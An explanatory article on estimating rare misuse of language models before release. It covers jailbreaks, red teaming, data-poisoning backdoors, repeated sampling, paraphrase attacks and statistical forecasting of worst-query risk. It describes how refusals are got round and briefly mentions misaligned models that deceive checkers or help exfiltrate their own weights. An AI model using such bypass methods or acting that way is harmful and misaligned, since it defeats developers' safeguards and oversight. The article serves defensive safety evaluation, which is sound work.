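# Finding rare abuse of AI models before release: adversarial prompts, data poisoning and the decision to deploy

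## What edge-case abuse is and why ordinary tests miss it

Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, test each new model for misuse before they release it. Testers write prompts (the text a user types) asking for harmful help, then count how many of the answers would help someone do harm. These tests use far fewer prompts than users send after release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which held 2,100. In July 2025, ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, and the audience has grown since. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as putting it at 1.2 billion weekly users, up from one billion two months earlier.

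Edge-case abuse is deliberate harmful use of an AI model that succeeds only with rare prompts, rare answers or unusual conditions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a failure too rare to turn up among a few thousand test prompts can still turn up among billions of real ones. Anthropic's article of the same name gives the example of a trick that fails thousands of times in testing and then works around the millionth attempt.

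### Abuse, accident and misalignment

Abuse differs from other ways an AI system can do harm mostly in who intends the harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Their example is a hacker who gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. In a mistake, nobody intends harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.

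Misalignment, in their usage, means that the system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, for instance by giving confident answers that human checkers accept, even though it has information showing they are wrong. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the model picked up in training. Because the definition depends on the developer's intent rather than the user's, a chatbot that refuses to help a user build a weapon is not misaligned if its developer wanted it to refuse.

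These categories can overlap. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its parameters, which would be both misuse and misalignment. For testing, though, abuse is very different from accident, because an abuser searches for the rare case deliberately and persistently. Accidents happen by chance, and ordinary safety engineering handles them fairly well.

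How much a successful abuse matters depends on how much more the model enables a misuser to do than the tools already available. This difference is called capability gain, or uplift. An answer that repeats a public encyclopaedia provides almost no uplift.

### Why a model that refuses can still answer

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. The model learns any dangerous knowledge in that text along with the rest. The developer then trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. This later training includes refusal training, which makes the model likely to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is any further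 training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.

Refusal training makes a model less likely to reveal dangerous knowledge, but doesn't remove that knowledge. Shah and colleagues would like to remove dangerous capabilities altogether, but wrote in 2025 that this had remained technically elusive and might damage too many legitimate uses. At each step, the network produces a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Always taking the most likely token tends to give flat, repetitive prose, and only one answer per prompt, so developers accept some randomness. The same prompt can then get a refusal one time and something else another time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found queries for which harmful answers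 appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as refusal training. Another example is a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers also limit access, for example by reserving a risky capability for vetted users, and monitor use for signs of an attack. Anyone can download, run and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs a copy can leave out some of these safeguards, such as the classifier and the monitoring.

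A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Most jailbreaks work on a narrow range of forbidden requests, but a universal jailbreak works on a wide range, so the abuser doesn't have to start again for each one.

Developers look for jailbreaks by red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as the people who would misuse it. Real attackers may put in far more effort than a company's own testers, so Shah and colleagues would give the red team unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a classifier set to a looser threshold. They would also keep the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, because the two groups might otherwise share blind spots. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also test advanced models, often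 before release. In all of these tests, a human or a model has to judge whether an answer counts as harmful.

The results may go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues describe two versions. A developer can argue that the model lacks the capability to do the harm. If the model has the capability, the developer has to use red-teaming results to argue that the safeguards will hold, and rare failures make that argument harder to support.

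### Three meanings of "edge case"

People use "edge case" to mean three different things, which need different tests. Suppose a cinema runs a chatbot and tells it never to reveal how a film ends.

A failure can be rare because the prompt that triggers it is rare. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers thousands of questions about a new thriller but gives away the ending whenever a customer uses the film's working title. Testers will find the problem only if they try that title, however many times they ask the usual questions.

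**A failure can be a rare answer to a common prompt.** Customers' most common question is what the film is about. The chatbot describes only the premise in 99,999 answers out of 100,000, but gives away the ending in one. The tester already has the right prompt but needs to ask it many more times.

Some requests fall on the border of the policy. Suppose a cinema's AI model must not reveal a film's ending, and a parent asks whether the dog survives because her son will be inconsolable if it doesn't. The cinema's managers might disagree about whether the dog's fate counts as the ending. More testing will not settle the matter, because they have not decided what the rule covers.

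Edge-case abuse concerns rare prompts and rare answers. Borderline requests still affect the measured failure rate, because it depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other non-refusals, and all of those plus gibberish. Google's open-weight model Gemma produced non-refusals 14.14 percent of the time and almost no gibberish. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS had far fewer non-refusals but produced gibberish 6.10 percent of the time. Counting non-refusals as failures therefore raises Gemma's failure rate most, and adding gibberish raises GPT-OSS's.

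Drawing the line too strictly can also make a model refuse requests it ought to answer. XSTest, one of the eight test sets that Kaur examined, includes 250 safe prompts to measure how often this happens.

### What a clean test leaves open

The effect of scale is easy to calculate. Let *e* be the chance that one query produces a failure, so that the query passes with probability 1 − *e*. If *n* queries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, they all pass with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

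1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

The average number of failures is *n* times *e*. The table gives both figures for a test the size of AdvBench (a common set of 520 harmful requests), a test of 3,000 prompts, and a million queries after release.

| Failure rate per query | Chance of at least one failure in 520 prompts | In 3,000 prompts | In 1 million queries | Average failures in 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
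| 1 in 1,000 | 41% | 95% | nearly 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05% | 0.3% | 63% | 1 |

Angell and colleagues use the figures in the bottom row, a million queries a day and one failure in a million, and approximate the formula by *n* × *e*, which comes to 1. That is the average number of failures per day, not the probability of seeing at least one. The probability is about 63 percent, since some days have more than one failure and others have none. The approximation is only good when *n* × *e* is well below one.

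The rate *e* is also an average, so two very different models can have the same value. At a rate of one in a million, every prompt might fail once in a million answers, or one prompt in a million might fail every time. A million customers typing whatever comes to mind would see the same expected number of failures from either model, but the second is more useful to an abuser, because a prompt that always works can be found once and then reused or posted online. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to that prompt shows the harmful behaviour. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among a given number of prompts.

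Testers usually need to work backwards from a test result to estimate how high *e* could be. Suppose they run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, the probability of a clean run would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At any higher rate, a clean run would be less likely, so the 95 percent upper bound on *e* is about 0.1 percent. For *n* trials, the bound is the solution to (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

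A rate of 0.1 percent means about 1,000 failures in a million queries. The clean test does not rule out that many, though the true number may well be zero. Lowering the bound to one failure per million would take about three million clean trials, and the public test sets are far smaller. Kaur calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 0.57 percent, or one in 174, after no harmful answers in 520 prompts, and as high as one in 701 after a clean run on all 2,100 prompts of the largest set.

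Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. The rule gives an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has shown. It has been in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. When a trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. In an AI test, the detection method is the judge. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the true rate can be twice as high as the rule suggests, so 3,000 trials with no harmful answers detected support an upper limit of 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

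### When the trials are not independent

The calculation so far assumes that test prompts are independent, but often they aren't. People tend to write them in families, from a template or by paraphrasing, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average family size and *ρ* is the correlation within families. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 1,580 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation, but the real bound is clearly looser than 3/*n*.

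Attackers break the assumption more thoroughly because they learn. The formula gives every attempt the same chance *e* of success, but an attacker can read each refusal and change the next prompt accordingly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, and that the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the chance by a tenth of its current value. The probability of at least one success in eighty attempts would then be about 88 percent, compared with 0.8 percent if the chance stayed at its starting value. Once a prompt works, the attacker can also use it again.

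A low failure rate on a fixed list of prompts is therefore weak evidence about a patient attacker. Red teamers do adapt, which helps, but Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting afresh, with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. By that standard, a month of skilled red teaming may amount to a handful of trials, though each can be far more informative than a prompt from a list. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt.

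### Two routes to a hidden failure

An abuser can search the finished model for an input that already triggers a failure the tests missed. Jailbreakers do this, and so do red teamers, who hope to find such inputs first.

The abuser can also create such an input earlier through data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Developers gather much of that data from the open web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning may create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A prankster might publish web pages that lead the cinema's chatbot to reveal the ending whenever a customer includes a certain nonsense phrase. The prankster would need only one attempt, but nobody else would type the phrase. The cinema could therefore run three million ordinary questions without a failure, and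 its bound of one in a million would be correct only for customers who do not know the phrase.

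## Estimating how often a model will produce rare harm

A test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the average failure rate, but it doesn't distinguish a query that the model nearly answered harmfully from one that it would refuse a million times in a row. Testers can learn more from the same queries by measuring how close each one came to producing a harmful answer. They can then estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the test, although the estimates depend on assumptions about untried queries.

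### Three measures of risk

Let *x* be a query and *o* an answer that the model samples for it. Let *B*(*o*) be 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability of the query is

*p*(*x*) = P(*B*(*o*) = 1, given *x*).

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a judge will label a sampled answer harmful. It depends on the model, the sampling settings and the judge as well as the query. A single answer is scored only as harmful (1) or not (0), but sampling a thousand answers will usually distinguish a query with an elicitation probability of 0.01 from one with 0.0001.

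Jones and colleagues build three measures of risk from this number. The worst-query risk of *n* queries is the largest of *p*(*x*₁), …, *p*(*x*ₙ). The behaviour frequency is the share of all queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold τ, such as 0.5, so it counts only queries that produce the harm routinely. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the *n* queries once:

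1 − (1 − *p*(*x*₁)) × (1 − *p*(*x*₂)) × … × (1 − *p*(*x*ₙ)).

The measures can rank models differently on safety. Suppose three cinemas each run a chatbot that must not reveal how a film ends, and each chatbot receives 10,000 queries.

| Chatbot | Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Share of queries above 0.5 | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 for every query | 0.0001 | 0 | 63% |
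| B | 0.4 for one query, 0 for the rest | 0.4 | 0 | 40% |
| C | 0.6 for one query, 0 for the rest | 0.6 | 0.01% | 60% |

Chatbot A has the highest aggregate risk and by far the lowest worst-query risk. A cinema that can't tolerate a single leaked ending should worry most about A. Someone who wants endings on demand would prefer C, because its one bad query leaks an ending six times out of ten. B and C are not very different, but only C has a nonzero behaviour frequency, because the threshold falls between them.

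An abuser willing to script repeated queries could also use A. Jones and colleagues found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful output testers can miss when they sample only one answer per prompt. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without adding a jailbreak. The models were two of Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. Each model answered each request once by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, and then 10,000 times by random sampling. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

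| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With up to about 1,000 samples per request, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but with more samples it gave them to more requests.

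With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a figure of 63 percent even if no answer were harmful. The low result for Olmo suggests that this judge made such errors less often.

The right-hand column treats a request that produced one harmful answer the same as a request that produced 5,000. It is also expensive, at more than three million answers per model. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with the expense by predicting the column from far fewer attempts. If a request produces harm with probability θ on each attempt, *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. They assume that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Averaged over the requests, the share that has still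 produced nothing harmful then shrinks in proportion to *N*⁻ᵅ when *N* is large. The exponent α is small when many requests have a θ close to zero. If a share *s* of the requests has produced harm after *n* attempts, the share after *N* attempts will be about

1 − (1 − *s*) × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ.

Suppose that after 100 attempts at each request, 30 percent of requests have produced harm from one model, with α = 0.1, and 20 percent from another, with α = 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, the formula gives 44 percent for the first model and 68 percent for the second, so their order reverses. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they compared two attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The method that did worse on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

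With 100 attempts per request, their formula predicted the share at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (their introduction gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline. However, the Beta assumption rules out a θ of exactly zero, so the formula implies that every request will eventually produce harm. The data can't test this implication, because a hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a θ of zero from one in a million. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted α may change with the set of requests or the method of attack.

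### Importance sampling

A developer may want to know the elicitation probability of one particular request, rather than the share of many requests that produce harm. Estimating a small probability by counting harmful answers takes many samples. With *k* samples and probability *p*, the typical relative error is about 1/√(*kp*). If *p* is one in 10,000, getting the error down to 10 percent takes a million samples. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples leave a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

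Importance sampling draws the answers from a different model, one that gives harmful answers much more often, and then corrects for the substitution. Let *P*(*o*) be the probability that the tested model gives the answer *o*, and *Q*(*o*) the probability that the substitute, known as the proposal model, gives it. The elicitation probability is a sum over all possible answers:

*p*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*o*) × *B*(*o*).

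Multiplying and dividing every term by *Q*(*o*) leaves the sum unchanged:

*p*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*o*) × [*P*(*o*)/*Q*(*o*)] × *B*(*o*).

This is now an average over the proposal model's answers, in which each harmful answer has the weight *P*(*o*)/*Q*(*o*). Testers draw *k* answers from the proposal, add up the weights of the harmful ones and divide by *k*. If the proposal gives a harmful answer 5,000 times as often as the tested model does, that answer has a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can give every harmful answer that the tested model can.

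Being correct on average is not enough if single estimates vary wildly. Their variance is

(1/*k*) × [Σ *P*(*o*)² × *B*(*o*)/*Q*(*o*) − *p*(*x*)²],

which becomes large if *Q* is tiny for a harmful answer that the tested model gives relatively often. The ideal proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the tested model. Every weight would then equal *p*(*x*), and one draw would give the exact result. Nobody can sample from this ideal in practice, but a good proposal comes close to it.

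Suppose a cinema's chatbot spoils the film in one answer out of 10,000. The proposal model spoils it in half of its answers, with the same mix of wordings, so each spoiler has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 500 draws, about 250 are spoilers, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a typical error of 4 or 5 percent. Simple counting would need five million answers to be as precise. If the cinema drew only 500 answers from the chatbot itself, it would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no spoilers.

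Now suppose the proposal rarely produces the chatbot's most common kind of spoiler. Nine-tenths of the chatbot's spoilers name the murderer, and the rest describe the final scene. The proposal describes the final scene in half of its answers but names the murderer in only one out of 1,000. In 61 percent of runs, none of the 500 draws will name the murderer, and the estimate will be about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. A run in which exactly one draw names the murderer will give about 0.00019, nearly twice the true value. The average over many runs is still right, but a tester who does one run will probably underestimate the risk.

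Angell and colleagues' real proposals saved less than the well-matched one in the example. They matched simple counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. On most requests, 1,000 weighted samples agreed well with 10,000 ordinary ones. That comparison excluded requests whose 10,000 ordinary samples contained nothing harmful, so it could not check the smallest estimates, one of which was about one in 200 billion.

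The method also needs the model's parameters, which outside testers often don't have. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a different sampling technique, a random walk that drifts towards rare outputs. So far they have tried it mainly on the readability of text from a small model trained on children's stories.

### Rewording a request

Estimates that needed less computation allowed Angell and colleagues to test how much the wording of a request matters. They had xAI's Grok-3 paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Paraphrasing often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million for the original wording and 0.19 for the worst paraphrase.

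Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, so fresh samples are a useful check. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 tries at each wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the originals and 61 percent of the worst paraphrases. An estimate for one wording therefore gives little idea of what will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

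A developer can do better by treating the tested queries as a sample from all the queries people might send. Let *F*(τ) be the share of tested queries with an elicitation probability of τ or less. If new queries come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if one in 1,000 tested queries exceeds the threshold, 1,000 new queries have a 63 percent chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues tried this on their 7,725 paraphrases, using a random 30 percent to predict the worst-query risk of the other 70 percent. The predictions matched the results closely.

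This was a fairly easy test. With 25 paraphrases per request and a random split, nearly every request had paraphrases in both groups, so the "unseen" queries were mostly new versions of requests already tested. The method also can't predict anything worse than the worst query in the test. If no tested query exceeds τ, *F*(τ) is 1 and the formula gives a risk of zero for any number of new queries. Predicting the risk from a million queries after testing a thousand requires some way to extrapolate.

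### Rare prompts in very small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on models small enough to measure the true probabilities directly. The models had one, two or four layers and always gave their most likely next token. Wu and Hilton fed them random inputs, such as jumbled pieces of Python code, and chose tokens that the models produced with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

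One group of methods used importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the token and then reweights the results to correct for this. The other used activation extrapolation, which records numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often they would be extreme enough to produce the token. Importance sampling did better, and both beat simple counting.

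Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the rare output. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers. Any method that relies on finding a backdoor's unknown trigger phrase faces a similar problem.

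Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same small models. They report that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that produces the token and gives an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer testing a real model would not know. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

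How heavily underestimates are penalized can change which method scores better. Parulekar and Liu's method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones, just as a one-in-a-million chance equals six one-in-ten chances in a row. When errors in both directions counted about equally, it scored better than Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, Wu and Hilton's method could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic misuse has good reason to prefer overestimates.

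These experiments concern single tokens, which a developer could filter out. Harmful answers are much longer, and many wordings can do the same damage.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from the worst queries to full-sized models without searching for those rare queries. They measure how likely each of a modest number of queries is to elicit harmful output, then extend the trend in the highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries.

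To get a trend that they can extend, they convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

where log is the natural logarithm. Probabilities can't go above 1, so a straight line through them would eventually give nonsense. The score has no upper or lower limit, and it rises whenever *p* rises.

Let *S*(ψ) be the survival function, the share of queries with a score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods, the highest value in a large sample tends to follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They draw an analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing power used rises. They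 suggest that picking the worst of more and more queries is a similar kind of optimisation, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of a value above ψ is 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β). Far out in the upper tail ε is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is then almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives

log *S*(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β,

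which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues write it as log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative, and fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test.

The forecast for *n* queries is the score *Q* that one query in *n* exceeds. By definition *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*, so

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*, and therefore *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Converting back gives the worst-query risk as *p* = e^(−e^(−*Q*)). In Jones and colleagues' paper, the formula for *Q* has a minus sign in front of *b*, which doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has a plus sign there.

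To see how the forecast works and why the sign matters, suppose the worst-query risk is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. For simplicity, the line goes through only these two points.

| Queries | −log *p* | Score | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
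| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 |

Every tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score, which cuts −log *p* by a third. The risk grows a hundredfold between the first two rows but only about fourfold between the last two. In this example, *a* is about −5.68 and *b* about −19.5. With the printed minus sign, the formula would give a risk of 0.986 for 100 queries, but the measured risk was one in a million.

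A developer can use the same line to find the behaviour frequency by setting *p* to the threshold and solving for *n*. Here an elicitation probability of 0.5 gives an *n* of about 2.4 billion, so roughly one query in 2.4 billion would produce harm more than half the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries on each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, all of which newer models have since replaced. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual risk.

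Sampling enough answers to every query would have taken too much computation, so most tests instead used the calculated probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword within it. The results were compared with those of a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the ordinary queries largely determine the curve's shape.

| | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
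|---|---|---|
| Average error for worst-query risk, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average error for behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error for aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

When forecasting misuse risk from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the true worst-query risk, compared with 72 percent across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28 percent of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even an error by a large factor could be a small absolute difference, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Still, a developer can't tell from a single forecast whether it is within one order of magnitude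 of the true risk.

Counting only one particular sentence as harm is also too narrow, because a model could give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those containing a keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst of the test queries would remain the worst. When the risk was below 0.5 among the test queries but above 0.5 in the larger set, the forecast correctly exceeded 0.5 in 75 percent of cases. This is better evidence for the method than the larger experiment, though it covers one model and a shorter extrapolation.

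### Where the forecast can go wrong

Ten queries are not many for fitting a line. In the invented example, if the measured risk at 1,000 queries were three times too low, the forecast for a million queries would be about 0.014 instead of 0.065. If it were three times too high, the forecast would be about 0.19. Using 1,000 test queries instead of 100 reduced the average error of Jones and colleagues' method for worst-query risk by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, but hardly improved the log-normal method.

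Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically where the forecast error comes from. Part of it is noise from the random choice of test queries. With ten points, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which fits with Jones and colleagues' finding that only about a third of their forecasts were too low. Another part arises when the true tail curves away from the straight line, which can make the forecast wrong in either direction.

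The most worrying case is a test that contains no examples of a rare type of query. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a case where one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts after release would include about a hundred. A line fitted to the test results would describe the ordinary prompts well but miss the dangerous ones. No forecasting method could do better if the ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare type.

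This also happened with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which came from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families and had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

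Those 250 prompts were a random sample from the same set as the 2,050, so the error didn't come from a change in what users asked. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each topic with one model and one set of instructions, which probably made them more alike than real prompts are, so their low rate of underestimates may not carry over to real traffic.

The forecast also assumes that people will send the same mix of queries after release as the testers used before it. Developers can make the test queries more realistic by using real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI then counts the undesired answers directly, without extrapolating. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series,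 its predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were around tenfold. Much of the error came from imperfections in the simulation rather than from changes in users' prompts.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages and adversarial testing remains necessary. A developer could apply the Gumbel-tail method to the same conversations to estimate rarer failures, but past conversations can't include jailbreaks that people will invent for the new model.

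Attackers who adapt, or who use software to optimise their prompts, are a more basic problem, because the forecast treats queries as random draws from a fixed collection. A developer can use the forecast to estimate roughly what a crowd of unskilled abusers will come across, but not to set an upper limit on what a skilled attacker could find.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small group, which stands in for the test, and a large group, which stands in for use after release. They forecast the large group's highest scores from the small group and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error.

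A model could also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous, for example if ordinary prompts became as risky as the worst ones. In one trial with no safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of harm rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore ignores any part of an adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score.

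The method was tested on a harmless stand-in for jailbreaking. A small Qwen3 model was given a secret password and told never to reveal it, then sent prompts designed to extract it. Only 0.32 percent of the prompts were particularly effective, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, or the typical error by a factor of nearly eight. Simply training the model to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

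The advantage was less clear elsewhere. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the model's answers. A gentler version left the model almost unchanged, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new groups of prompts.

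Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. The password score depended only on the first token of the answer, so training could have lowered it by making the model reveal the password later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of its answers, and the trained version in none.

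Training requires scoring as many prompts as the forecast is meant to cover, so it saves effort only if the developer needs many forecasts afterwards. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them only on the kinds of prompts used in training, so a new type of jailbreak could be much more effective than forecast.

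## Searching for prompts that make a model misbehave

The forecasting methods treat prompts as random draws, but a determined abuser looks for prompts that work. Testers can do the same before release by trying some prompts, scoring the answers, and using the scores to choose what to try next. The search is most useful if the prompts it finds have high elicitation probabilities, differ from one another, and resemble something a person might type.

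### Why the most effective prompt is not enough

Many search methods train one language model, the attacker, to write prompts for the model under test, the target. Let π(*x*) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt *x*. Its average success rate is

Σ π(*x*) × *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the elicitation probability. This average can't exceed the largest *p*(*x*), so an attacker gets the best possible score by writing the single most effective prompt every time. Suppose a cinema's chatbot gives away a film's ending when customers ask for a review in rhyme. An attacker trained only for success may write thousands of requests for rhyming reviews and never try the film's working title, which also works. The cinema would fix the rhymes and release a chatbot that still leaks.

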